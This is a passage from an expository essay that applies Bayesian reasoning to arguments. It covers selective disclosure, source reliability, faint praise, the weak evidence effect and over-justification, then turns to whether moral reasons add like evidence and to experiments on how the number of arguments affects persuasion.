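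A limit on space also makes the number of reasons less informative. If the leaflet has room for three reasons, an advocate with ten shows three, and so does one with four. Three reasons therefore mean only that she had at least three, which has a probability of 0.94 if the claim is true and 0.88 if it is false. The ratio is 1.07, so a full leaflet is almost no evidence. If the leaflet has only two reasons, she ran out. The ratio is then 0.53, so the leaflet is evidence against the claim.

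### Why a sceptical reader can force disclosure

The example assumed that the advocate shows everything favourable. Economists have a reason to expect this when readers are suspicious enough. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom analysed a game of persuasion in which a seller knows how good a product is and can prove what he claims. He can withhold information but cannot lie. The buyer knows this and assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out, so in equilibrium the seller reveals everything.

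Suppose an advocate is equally likely to have any number of reasons from zero to ten, and a reader who sees none guesses the average, five. An advocate with six or more then does better to show them. Silence now comes only from advocates with zero to five reasons, so the reader lowers her guess to 2.5, and those with three, four or five show theirs too. Her guess falls to one, so the advocate with two reasons shows them, and then to a half, so the advocate with one shows it. Only an advocate with no reasons stays silent. The same reasoning applies to advocates who show only some of their reasons, so a reader who sees three can conclude that there were only three.

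Full disclosure breaks down if the reader isn't sure that the advocate has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Imagine a 50% chance that a campaign group has a study of hens. If published, the study would leave readers with a credence anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The group publishes it if that credence is higher than the one readers would hold if they heard nothing. In equilibrium, the group hides any study that would leave readers below 0.41, and readers who hear nothing settle at 0.41, since some silent groups have no study and others have an unfavorable one. If readers think it 90% likely that the group has a study, the threshold drops to 0.24. The group discloses every study only when readers are certain that it has one.

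Disclosure can also have a downside for whoever discloses, a case that Robert Verrecchia examined in 1983. If every group has a study but dislikes publishing as much as losing 0.1 of its readers' credence, groups hide studies that would leave that credence below 0.2. Each reason a writer adds takes up space and tries the reader's patience, so a missing minor reason is weaker evidence against the conclusion than a missing major one.

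Readers may also be too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran a disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders tended to withhold unfavourable information, and receivers were not suspicious enough about what was missing.

### Allowing for the source

Advocates are sometimes wrong or dishonest about the reasons they do give. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat the reader as uncertain about two things, the claim and the reliability of whoever reports the evidence. If the claim is true, the probability of the report is

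P(report | C) = P(report | C, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | C, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

and the same formula with not-C gives its probability if the claim is false. Dividing one by the other produces a single likelihood ratio that covers both the message and the messenger. A known liar has a ratio below 1, so his word for a claim counts against it.

Hahn and colleagues plot how credence changes as evidence gets stronger when the source has only a 0.6 chance of being reliable. The table below uses their four strengths of evidence, but the probabilities that produce them are invented. It also assumes that an unreliable source would make the same report half the time, whether or not the claim is true, and that the reader starts with a credence of 0.5.

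| Evidence probable if true / if false | Its likelihood ratio | Credence, reliable source | Credence, source 0.6 likely to be reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 / 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Near 1 / near 0 | Trillions | Near 1 | 0.80 |

With the doubtful source, the reader's credence can't exceed 0.80 however impressive the evidence sounds, because an unreliable source could report impressive evidence as easily as any other kind. An advocate who keeps adding stronger findings on her own authority soon reaches this limit. She would do better to give the reader a way to check one of them.

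Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine message and source in roughly this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students read dialogues about topics such as the safety of a drug. The speaker had read about either one experiment or fifty that found no harm, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address like excitingnews@wowee.com. The students thought the listener should be more convinced by fifty experiments than by one, and by *Science* than by the email. Fifty experiments in *Science* raised their ratings by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

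The other experiment measured participants' own beliefs by having 120 undergraduates rate whether an energy drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after a message from a spam email or an independent consumer watchdog. The strongest message cited test results, a weaker one cited athletes' endorsements, and the weakest focused on the bubbles and the name. The endorsements changed beliefs more when they came from the watchdog. The source made no significant difference to the other two messages, but with only twenty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. Even the test results from the watchdog left the average belief at 7.6 out of 10. Hahn and colleagues see this as a sign of the limit, though they add that people often avoid the ends of a scale.

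They also suggest that distrust may explain the long-standing puzzle of why people revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires when experimenters draw coloured chips from a bag and ask which of several bags they came from. Participants who doubt that the draws are random should revise their beliefs less, and in many of these experiments they would be right to doubt it, because the experimenter has fixed the draws beforehand.

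A reader can learn about a source from the argument itself. Hahn and colleagues remark that the more thorough and structured a new acquaintance's argument is, the more expert we would take her to be. Suppose a reliable source gives a detailed, well-organised case 80% of the time and an unreliable one 30% of the time. Seeing such a case raises the reader's probability that the source is reliable from 0.6 to 0.8, and her limit in the table rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The extra detail can have this effect even if it adds no new reasons.

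### Damned by faint praise

A maths teacher's letter recommends James for a mathematics degree because he is punctual and always does his best to look smart. The letter hurts his case, even though both qualities are good and Bayes' rule appears to imply that good news never does harm. The teacher would surely have mentioned James's mathematics if there had been anything good to say about it.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, analyse the omission as an implicit argument from ignorance. In their model, a source can affirm a point, deny it or say nothing, so silence has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the teacher would leave out James's maths ability 10% of the time if he is good at maths and 60% of the time if he isn't. The silence then has a ratio of 1/6. If punctuality has a ratio of 1.2 in his favour, the whole letter has a ratio of 0.2 and lowers a credence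 of 0.5 to 0.17. A tutor who meets James once a term would leave out his maths about as often either way, so the silence has a ratio of about 1 and the same letter raises credence slightly, to about 0.55.

Harris and colleagues tested this with 95 undergraduates, who read James's application and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. The maths teacher's remark about punctuality and smartness lowered ratings when it was the only reason given, but raised them when it followed a paragraph praising James's sharp mind, even though that praise had already brought the average to 77.5. The remark had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. The rise after strong praise is hard to explain with theories in which people average the reasons they hear, since a weak reason should lower a strong average.

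The students also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor was to stay silent in each case. Bayes' rule applied to each student's own estimates predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. That is respectable for predictions of individual judgments without any fitted parameters. Only four students gave estimates that predicted no effect, so it is less impressive that none of them showed one. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) present the analysis as a general framework for when weak praise should backfire.

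If a letter never mentions James's mathematical ability, a longer letter is stronger evidence that he is weak at mathematics. A teacher who spends four paragraphs on his punctuality, handwriting and team spirit had room for a sentence on mathematics. If the teacher would leave out a good student's ability only 2% of the time in a letter of that length, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 1/30. Similarly, an attack on battery cages that never mentions the hens gives a reader more reason to suspect that the hens are fine if it spends four hundred words on the smell, the architecture and the traffic than if it spends forty.

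### Weak evidence and the Stick Contest

The omission in James's letter is easy to identify, but often a reader has no particular missing reason in mind and notices only that the best one given is poor. Psychologists call a fall in belief after weak supporting evidence the weak evidence effect. One explanation is that a weak argument prompts people to think of better ones on the other side. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), propose that people ask why an advocate would choose weak evidence.

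In their model, a speaker prefers evidence that would persuade a naive listener, who takes whatever he sees at face value. Her chance of choosing an item is proportional to the credence the naive listener would have in her side after seeing it, raised to a power β. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always shows her strongest item when β is large. A more sophisticated listener knows this and uses the item she showed to infer what evidence she had to choose from.

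Barnett and colleagues built a game around the model. Two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. Each may show one stick to a judge, who otherwise sees none. One contestant wins money if the judge decides the average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. The game avoids the vagueness of verbal arguments because everyone knows exactly how strong the evidence could have been.

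The probabilities are easy to work out if the sticks come in whole inches and all lengths are equally likely. Before seeing any stick, the judge should have a credence of 0.47 that the average is above five (it is exactly five 7% of the time). The contestant who wants a long average then shows one:

| Stick shown | Credence if he chose it at random | Credence if it is his longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 0.54 | 0.03 |
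| 7 inches | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 inches | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 inches | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A six-inch stick by itself is weak evidence for the arguer's claim, but if it is the best of five, it is nearly conclusive evidence against that claim. Even an eight-inch stick chosen the same way leaves the judge's credence about where it started.

In the experiment, 723 people recruited online passed the attention checks. They first saw the set 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 and said which stick each contestant would show. Then, as judges, they saw a single stick and rated how likely the average was to be long. The researchers could therefore compare what people expected of an advocate with how they reacted to one.

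Two thirds of the participants, 485 people, expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Their belief in the contestant's case after seeing weak evidence (a six-inch stick from the long side or a four-inch stick from the short side) averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 participants expected something less extreme, and their average was 50.1. An earlier sample of 708 people gave a similar result, with an average of 37.5 among those who expected the strongest stick.

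Participants' explanations fit the theory. One judge wrote that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". Some of those who expected weaker sticks thought a contestant might hold back on purpose, for example to "show some variation to gain trust". Barnett and colleagues connect this to a strong evidence effect, in which a speaker avoids using her best evidence because it might make her look biased. If many advocates do this, weak evidence counts less against a claim than the last column of the table implies.

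The average of 34.7 is also far above 0.03, so participants moved in the direction that suspicion requires, but only part of the way. The β that best fits their answers is 2.26, which describes an advocate with only a moderate preference for the most persuasive evidence. A contestant with that β who holds the sticks 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 and wants a long average would show the 9 about 36% of the time and the 2 about 3%.

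The comparison with rival models is less decisive. The main rival assumes that people lower their belief whenever evidence falls short of a minimum they expect, whoever presents it. In the main comparison, Barnett and colleagues' model scores −16.4 and the rival −13.3 on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better, but both figures have standard errors of more than nine. The link between expectations and reactions is stronger evidence, because the rival does not predict it. But the researchers did not assign people to their expectations, so people with different expectations may also have differed in other ways. Everyone also answered the question about contestants before acting as a judge, which may have prompted them to think about strategy.

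### Protesting too much

The advocate in these models suffers for showing too little, but she may also suffer for showing too much. If a colleague mentions that he had a sandwich for lunch and adds four reasons why this was a sensible choice, you begin to wonder whether it was. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues try to explain this suspicion as a rational inference.

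Pulapura and colleagues extend a finding about ordinary conversation to the giving of reasons. People tend to leave out what a listener could predict, so listeners look for an explanation when someone says it anyway. Told that "Alice went to the grocery store, and paid the cashier!", they infer that Alice doesn't always pay. Likewise, because giving reasons takes effort, a sensible speaker gives them only when she expects disagreement. A listener who hears reasons he didn't need can infer that she expected him to disapprove, and may suspect there is something to disapprove of.

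The model represents an opinion of an action as a bell curve over how good the action is. The speaker wants the listener to believe that the action's goodness exceeds a threshold. She values an utterance at the logarithm of the probability he will then assign to this, minus a penalty for speaking, and she usually but not always picks the more valuable option.

For example, in Pulapura and colleagues' settings, the threshold is 3, the cost of giving reasons is 1.5, and with a spread of 2 the reasons raise the centre of the listener's opinion by 2. A friendly listener, whose opinion is centred on 5, already gives a probability of 0.84 that the action is good enough, and reasons would raise it to 0.98. The gain in log probability is 0.15, far below the cost, so the speaker gives reasons only 21% of the time. For a hostile listener, whose opinion is centred on 0, reasons raise the probability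 from 0.07 to 0.31. That gain is 1.53, just above the cost, so she gives reasons 51% of the time. Hearing reasons therefore multiplies the odds that she had the hostile listener in mind, rather than the friendly one, by about two and a half.

The listener uses the reasons to update both his original opinion and the opinion he thinks the speaker expected him to have, then takes a weighted average of the two results, with weight λ on the second. Suppose he began at 5 and is sure that she expected 0. The reasons take the two opinions to 7 and 2, so his final opinion averages 7 − 5λ. If λ is above 0.4, four good reasons leave him with a lower opinion of the action than if she had said nothing.

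The answer depends on λ, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine. A speaker's expectation of disagreement should affect the listener's opinion only if she knows something he doesn't. If she has misjudged him, or he is notoriously hard to please, her defensiveness is no evidence about the action, and λ should be zero. If she has already heard several sensible people object, λ should be higher.

Pulapura and colleagues recruited 60 native English speakers from the United States and Britain for the experiment. Each participant read sixteen text-message conversations in which one character mentioned something she had done and gave either no reasons for it or four. Some of the actions were low-stakes, such as ordering a takeaway, and others were high-stakes, such as moving to a new flat. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how favourably the speaker had expected the other character to feel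 about the action and how favourably that character would feel now.

| Effect of giving four reasons | Low stakes | Change in the effect at high stakes | High stakes (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the opinion the speaker expected | −0.77 (−1.09 to −0.43) | +0.83 (0.35 to 1.30) | +0.06 |
| On the listener's opinion afterwards | +0.15 (−0.20 to 0.50) | +0.75 (0.28 to 1.22) | +0.90 |

The figures are in log-odds, with 95% intervals in brackets. At low stakes, giving reasons cut the odds of any given favourable rating of the expected opinion by more than half (e^−0.77 ≈ 0.46). Participants did infer that someone who justifies a takeaway expected criticism. Pulapura and colleagues describe high stakes as reversing this effect, but the two coefficients add up to almost exactly zero, so it is more accurate to say that high stakes removed it.

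The listener's final opinion improved only at high stakes, where reasons multiplied the odds of a more favourable rating by about 2.5. At low stakes, giving four reasons led to about the same opinion as giving none. Reasons never significantly lowered the final opinion, although the model allows for it. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that at low stakes the reasons raised the listener's opinion and the inference about the speaker lowered it by a similar amount. That is possible, but the reasons may also have had little effect, because the interval for low stakes includes a modest improvement.

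In a shorter report on the same experiment, Pulapura, Rohde and Lai call the high-stakes actions atypical and explain that the listener prompted the speaker to elaborate only in those conversations. Reasons may therefore have seemed natural because the listener had asked for them, whatever the stakes. An experiment that varied the request and the action separately could settle this.

It is also unclear whether there is a best number of reasons. Some participants found it hard to judge an action with no information, so one or two reasons might have worked better than either none or four. Two participants thought the speaker was showing off her virtue, and some people are just talkative. Either could explain excessive reasons, and neither needs to count against the action. Participants also rated how a fictional character would feel about an action, so the ratings show little about how much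 four reasons do or should change anyone's own credence in a disputed claim.

The suspicion should be weak for an essay on battery cages. Everyone knows people disagree about them, so a writer who gives four reasons reveals nothing surprising about what she expects from her readers. It should be stronger when a company publishes four hundred words on why its eggs are perfectly safe when nobody has suggested otherwise.

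### Length as a sign of effort

Long arguments used to take a long time to write. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how this kind of effort can carry information. Employers may reasonably prefer applicants with a qualification that teaches nothing useful, provided that able people can obtain it more easily, because the effort required discourages the people whom employers want to avoid.

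An argument can work in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks a writer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful writer produces a long, detailed case 80% of the time, while a careless writer does so only 20% of the time. A long case then raises the probability that the writer is careful to 0.8. If she reports that she searched for contrary studies and found none, the reader can trust that report more. With the figures used for searches above, the report raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the writer were equally likely to be careful or careless. The length of the case accounts for this difference, even if the reader found no further reasons in the extra pages.

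Language models have made long, detailed prose almost effortless to produce. If careful and careless writers both produce a long case 90% of the time, its length has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's credence returns to 0.69. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a preprint by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studies this kind of change in job applications on the online marketplace Freelancer.com. Employers there were willing to pay more for workers whose applications were closely tailored to the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards. This evidence concerns cover letters, which employers read to learn about the writer. The reader of an argument also wants to know about the claim, and a good reason supports the claim regardless of who wrote it.

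When text takes little effort to produce, the number of reasons also becomes weaker evidence. In the Poisson example, the advocate had an average of 6 reasons if the claim was true and 5 if it was false. Suppose a language model adds an average of twenty more in either case, and a reader can't tell them from the real ones. The averages become 26 and 25, and each reason now multiplies the odds by only 1.04. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.58 for eight reasons to 1.10 for twenty-eight, and a ratio of 1.10 raises a credence of 0.5 only to 0.52. The reader can recover the lost evidence only by sorting the real reasons from the rest, and with twenty-eight to check, she takes on much of the effort that the writer saved.

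## Do moral reasons add up as evidence does?

The calculations so far have treated a reason against battery cages as evidence that using them is wrong, much as a clean trial is evidence that a drug is safe. But a hen's suffering also seems to be part of what makes caging her wrong, and the things that make an act wrong may not combine as pieces of evidence do.

### Reasons as evidence

Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star argue in *Reasons as Evidence* (2009), as they first did in 2008, that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if it is evidence that she ought to do it. Suppose John is crying out because his foot is stuck under the wheel of his car. His pain is a reason for a passer-by to help, and evidence that the passer-by ought to help. If the passer-by has promised to meet a friend in two minutes, the promise is a reason to hurry on, and weaker evidence that he ought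 to. On this view, the strength of a reason is how far it raises the probability that one ought to act. Kearns and Star add that people who weigh reasons carefully often work out what they ought to do, which would be miraculous if reasons were not evidence.

Nair's *“Adding Up” Reasons* (2021) combines this view with the Bayesian arithmetic, so that conditionally independent reasons to act add up in log-odds, as the results of drug trials do.

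Most of the counterexamples attack one half of the definition, the claim that all evidence that one ought to act is a reason to act. In one, a reliable newspaper reports that people are starving. The report is evidence that its readers ought to give to Oxfam, but the reason to give seems to be the starvation, not the report. Kearns and Star reply that someone who ignored the report might act wrongly even if the paper had made a mistake. In another, a woman knows that she makes good decisions and that she will accept a certain job next week. That is evidence that she ought to accept it, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to. Kearns and Star answer that it tells her nothing new while she remembers why she chose the job, and that it would be a reason if she forgot. Even if these replies fail, the Bayesian account of argument survives, because it needs only the other half of the definition, the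 claim that reasons are evidence.

Other cases challenge the claim that the Bayesian account does need, that a reason to do something is evidence that one ought to do it. A time bomb that nobody knows about is a reason for John to leave the building, though he has no evidence that he ought to leave. Kearns and Star answer that the evidence exists but John lacks it, just as a fingerprint can be evidence before a detective finds it. Buridan's ass, who stands between two identical bales of hay, is a harder case. The left bale is nutritious, which seems to be a reason to eat it, yet it is obviously false that he ought to eat that one in particular. Generous acts beyond the call of duty raise a similar doubt, since the good they do is a reason to perform them but may not be evidence that one ought to. Kearns and Star offer several replies without settling on one. A Bayesian can be more careful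 about which claim the reason supports. The fact that a stranger needs a kidney may have a high likelihood ratio for "it would be good to donate one" and a ratio near 1 for "you must donate one".

One fact can be a reason both for and against an act, even if reasons are evidence about what someone ought to do. Suppose a runner could win a race by tripping his rival. That the rival would fall is a reason to do it and a reason not to. No fact can raise the probability of both a claim and its negation, but "he ought to" and "he ought not to" are not negations of each other, because the act might be merely permissible. Suppose an observer starts with a credence of 0.8 that the act is merely permissible, 0.1 that he ought to do it and 0.1 that he ought not to. Learning that the rival would fall might change these to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, which raises both of the last two.

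### Weight and evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Weighing Reasons* uses "weight" for how much something directly matters in determining whether an act is permissible or required, and sets aside how a person should deliberate. The weight of a reason can differ from the evidence it provides, even when weights add.

Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016) gives the example of a film and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Suppose the film is worth $20 to a traveller and the dinner $15. Neither justifies the toll alone, but together they do. If she knows all this, her credence that she ought to cross is 0 when only the film is on offer and 1 when the restaurant is open as well. A concert worth $10 would add $10 of weight to the case for crossing, but her credence would stay at 1, so the concert would not be evidence that she ought to cross.

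If she is unsure what else might matter, the weights of her reasons do add up as evidence does. Suppose the net value of the considerations she has overlooked follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on zero with a width set by a scale s. If W is the net value of everything she has listed, the probability that she ought to cross is 1/(1 + e^(−W/s)), and the log-odds are W/s. With s at $5, each dollar of net value adds 0.2 to the log-odds. The film alone gives W = −$5, log-odds of −1 and a credence of 0.27. The film and the restaurant together give W = $10, log-odds of 2 and a credence of 0.88.

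With s at $10, the same two credences would be 0.38 and 0.73. The restaurant would be just as weighty a reason to cross, but only half as strong as evidence that she should, because more is in doubt. Anyone judging an argument therefore has to decide whether to score the weight of its reasons or their strength as evidence. A wise friend's remark that "you really should cross" might raise her credence more than the restaurant does, even though the remark has no weight of its own as a reason.

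### Reasons that do not add

If the only showing of the film clashes with the only sitting at the restaurant, each is still a reason to cross the bridge, but together they are no stronger than the better of the two. Nair suggests that this happens because both are derivative reasons. *The weight of reasons* defines basic reasons as those that count most fundamentally for or against an option, and derivative ones as reasons only because of how they relate to the basic ones. Crossing the bridge matters only as a way to reach the film or the dinner. Nair proposes that only non-derivative reasons for the same act are sure to add up, but he notes a difficulty, since the film and the dinner are derivative reasons to cross even when a person can enjoy both. He tentatively suggests letting reasons for different acts add up when one person can do both, and discounting them if doing one makes the other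 harder.

A better-known puzzle comes from Henry Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments* (2005). Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but some runners find the combination less unpleasant than either alone, and others find it so pleasant that it becomes a reason to run.

Bayes' rule can easily represent this. Suppose that a quarter of days are hot and dry, a quarter are cool and rainy, one in twenty is hot and rainy, and the rest are cool and dry. A runner ought to stay at home on 80% of the hot dry days and of the cool rainy ones, on 30% of the hot rainy days and on 10% of the cool dry ones, depending on how she slept and how her knee feels. Before she looks outside, her credence that she ought to stay at home is 0.46. It rises to 0.72 if she learns only that it is hot or only that it is raining, but falls to 0.30 if she learns both. Rain has a likelihood ratio of 3.0 on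 its own and 0.17 once she knows that it is hot. If she had treated heat and rain as conditionally independent, her credence would have risen to 0.88.

Prakken's example therefore refutes only the assumption of independence. It doesn't show that moral or practical reasons differ from ordinary evidence, because ordinary evidence behaves the same way. Nair imagines that John and Bill avoid each other. The fact that John will be at a party is evidence that exactly one of them will be there, and so is the fact that Bill will be there, but the two facts together rule this out.

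Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticizes a common way of arguing in ethics. James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, using the example of one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, though they differ only in that one kills and the other lets die. Kagan objects that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large one elsewhere, because factors need not contribute fixed amounts to a sum. Suppose that killing someone is twice as bad as letting him die, and that self-defence multiplies the badness by zero. Comparing two cases of self-defence would then reveal no difference between killing and letting die, but it would be false to conclude that there never is one.

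This refutes a theory on which each factor has a fixed weight and the weights add up. For the Bayesian it is another failure of independence. Learning that an act was a killing has a high likelihood ratio for wrongness in most cases, but a ratio near 1 for someone who already knows that it was self-defence. But it still means that a reader can't work out a reason's weight from one pair of examples and then use that number in a different argument.

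Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics without Principles* (2004), defending holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one context may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but perhaps not if you stole it from the library. Dancy also gives an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Suppose a red object normally looks red 95% of the time and a blue one 5% of the time. Looking red then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of being red. If the drug reverses these rates, the ratio becomes 1/19. Holism is already part of Bayesian theory, because the value of a piece of evidence depends on what else one knows.

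Some philosophers try to keep additivity anyway. Tucker (2022) claims in *A Holist Balance Scale* that a model of reasons as weights on a scale can accommodate weights that vary with context. Wolfgang Schwarz treats additivity as a rule for describing values properly, and says we should redescribe them until they add. If happiness seems better in a virtuous person than in a vicious one, perhaps what matters is that people get what they deserve. On that approach, the runner's reason was discomfort, not heat or rain. A reader who wants to add log-odds can follow this advice, but she has to decide what the basic reasons are before she starts counting.

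Dancy's position would threaten the Bayesian account only if it were more extreme. Kearns and Star explain why John's pain is evidence that one ought to help him by appealing to the regularity that one ought normally to help people in pain. If moral reasons changed from case to case with no pattern, nobody could estimate a likelihood ratio for a new case. But Dancy allows that some features are reasons by default, unless something in the context prevents this.

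Still, the ability to represent all these examples counts little in favor of Bayes' rule, because it can represent nearly any pattern. It gives the right answer for the runner only after someone supplies the figure for hot, wet days, and that figure comes from knowing what running in warm rain is like. Nair objects to theories that leave such interactions as brute facts, and the objection also applies to a Bayesian who offers only the arithmetic.

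### Five considerations about eggs

Suppose a campaigner offers this argument:

> The supermarket should stop selling eggs from caged hens. (1) Caged hens are miserable. (2) No hen can have a decent life in a cage. (3) A switch to free-range eggs would spare thousands of hens that misery. (4) The supermarket promised its customers that it would switch by this year. (5) Crowded cage sheds make the people who work in them ill.

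Three of the five items on the list concern the same effect, how badly the hens fare. One way to group the items is to ask what discovery would remove each of them.

| What it rests on | Items | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The hens' suffering | 1, 2, 3 | Proof that caged hens are content |
| The supermarket's promise | 4 | Proof that it never made one |
| The workers' health | 5 | Proof that the illness has another cause |

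Proof that caged hens are content would remove three of the five items at once, so those three count as one reason and the whole list is worth three. If each independent reason is of a kind that is right 65% of the time, a reader who starts at 0.5 should end at 0.865, while someone who counted five reasons would end at 0.957. The error grows if an opponent has two equally good independent reasons, such as the price of food for poor families and the livelihoods of egg farmers. A reader who counts five against two then ends at 0.865, while one who counts three against two ends at 0.65.

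The groups need not be equally strong, and double counting distorts the result most when the repeated reason is the strongest. If the suffering has a likelihood ratio of 4, the promise 1.5 and the illness 1.3, their product is 7.8, which raises the reader's credence from 0.5 to 0.886. Counting the suffering three times gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 125, and raises her credence to 0.992 instead.

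Items that state the same harm can never add weight to one another. In an example by Itai Sher, which Nair quotes, a medical treatment would prolong a patient's life by at least one year, and also by at least two. Both facts are reasons to take it, but adding their weights makes no sense, because living at least two more years already includes living at least one. Maguire and Snedegar (2020), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, discuss various distinct reasons that overlap like this and try to defend the ordinary picture of balancing reasons against the problem they pose.

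However, several items about one harm can add evidence. Suppose the campaigner had replaced item 1 with the experiments on how hard hens push to reach a perch, and item 2 with a study of their stress hormones. Having two studies would not make the hens' suffering any worse, but a reader who doubted that hens suffer would have more reason to believe it. If the three items overlapped as much as reports with a dependence level of 0.3, they would count as 1.7 reasons instead of one, and the whole list would count as 3.7 and justify a credence of 0.91.

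The hens' misery and the workers' illness belong in separate groups even though both are losses of welfare, because a utilitarian who thinks that only welfare matters still has two losses to count. Both groups rely on the premise that welfare matters. Few readers doubt this for the workers, but many more doubt it for the hens, and that doubt limits how much items 1 to 3 can add.

### What is a credence in a moral claim?

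All these figures rest on phrases like "a kind of reason that is right 65% of the time", and it is unclear how anybody could know that. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance, but nobody can look up whether cages were wrong. Kearns and Star's own account of evidence strengthens this worry. They argue that a telephone book that misprints John's number is still evidence that the printed number is his, because the book is right about Mary, Henry and many others. We can check those numbers by ringing Mary and Henry, but it is hard to say what the equivalent check would be for a moral argument.

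Much of a moral argument is factual. A reader can investigate whether hens suffer in cages, whether the supermarket made a promise and whether sheds make workers ill, and she can check how often she has been right on such questions. For the moral part, she can look at clear cases. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a trivial benefit, so a reason of that kind has a good record. But that record consists of other moral judgments, which may share an error. Aristotle defended slavery, and a reader of his time who tested her reasons for accepting it against clear cases might have found that they passed.

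The objection weakens the absolute figures much more than the comparisons between them. If the reliability of each reason could be anywhere from 55% to 75%, three independent reasons raise a reader's credence from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.65 and 0.96, a nearly useless range. But at every reliability in that range, a restatement adds nothing, so three reasons plus two restatements deserve exactly as much credence as the three reasons alone. A reader can therefore use the theory to detect double counting even if she can't use it to set her credence.

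What a moral credence is about depends on one's view of morality. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a credence of 0.7 that cages are wrong is a degree of belief in a fact. She has no way to check that fact, but the same is true of the number of hens alive in Rome on the day Caesar died. However, basic moral principles, if true, are usually thought to be necessarily true, like theorems, so she has to make sense of uncertainty about something that could not have been otherwise. She can use the same replies to the problem of logical omniscience that allow a mathematician to doubt Fermat's last theorem before its proof.

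Some anti-realists accept the error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended in *Ethics* (1977). It holds that ordinary moral claims presuppose objective values that don't exist, so they are all false. A convinced error theorist has a credence of 0 that cages are wrong, and no likelihood ratio can raise it. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in the error theory cannot have a credence above 0.9 that cages are wrong, and reading about hens cannot change that unless it also gives her evidence against the error theory. Other anti-realists think that moral claims are true or false by the standards a person would accept after full reflection. For them, a credence is a forecast of where that reflection would lead. Calibration is less of a problem for them than for realists, because people sometimes reflect for years and can compare their conclusions with what they had expected.

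Non-cognitivists have the hardest task in explaining credence in moral claims. A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson thought that to call cages wrong is mainly to express disapproval of them, and disapproval isn't true or false. Michael Smith argued in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002) that a credence can't simply be the strength of this disapproval. A person can be nearly certain that something is slightly wrong, or suspect that something is terribly wrong, and strength of feeling can't measure both how sure she is and how wrong she thinks it is. Andrew Sepielli replied in *Normative Uncertainty for Non-Cognitivists* (2012) that non-cognitivists can find a second quantity. If thinking an act wrong means being in favour of blaming people for it, how strongly someone favours blame can represent her certainty, and how much blame she favours can represent how wrong she thinks the act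 is.

Kearns and Star endorse an older complaint against Ayer and Stevenson, that their simple theories leave no difference between giving someone a reason and merely causing her to change her mind. If those theories were right, a reader persuaded by a fifth consideration because it was new would have responded no better than one persuaded because it made the list longer. Later non-cognitivists try to restore the difference, for example by asking whether a person's attitudes are consistent and well informed. A reader who counts the hens' misery three times, and would stop if somebody pointed it out, also fails that test.

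## Do people give extra reasons the weight the theory gives them?

Under the theory, counting the hens' misery three times is a mistake, and experiments can show whether people make such mistakes. Most of the relevant experiments collect attitude ratings, such as how good a plan seems, and few measure the strength of each reason. They can therefore show that people changed their attitudes in the wrong direction or without learning anything new, but rarely that they changed them too much.

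### More reasons from one speaker

People generally expect more arguments to be more persuasive. *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) reports an online survey of 249 people in which 59% expected many arguments to persuade better than few. Early experiments supported this expectation. In a mock trial by Bobby Calder, Chester Insko and Ben Yandell (1974), participants imagined they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. They judged the defendant guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments and less guilty when the defence did.

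A Bayesian juror would also move with each new argument. If the arguments are conditionally independent and each is of a kind that is right 65% of the time, one argument raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.65, four raise it to 0.92 and seven to 0.99. The result is therefore consistent with good reasoning but doesn't establish it, because someone who only counted the arguments would have moved in the same direction.

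Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) tested how the number and quality of arguments affect persuasion. Undergraduates read an editorial with three or nine arguments for a campus policy, either all strong or all weak. Some readers had a personal stake in the policy and others had little. Readers with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Readers with more at stake found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones less persuasive than three.

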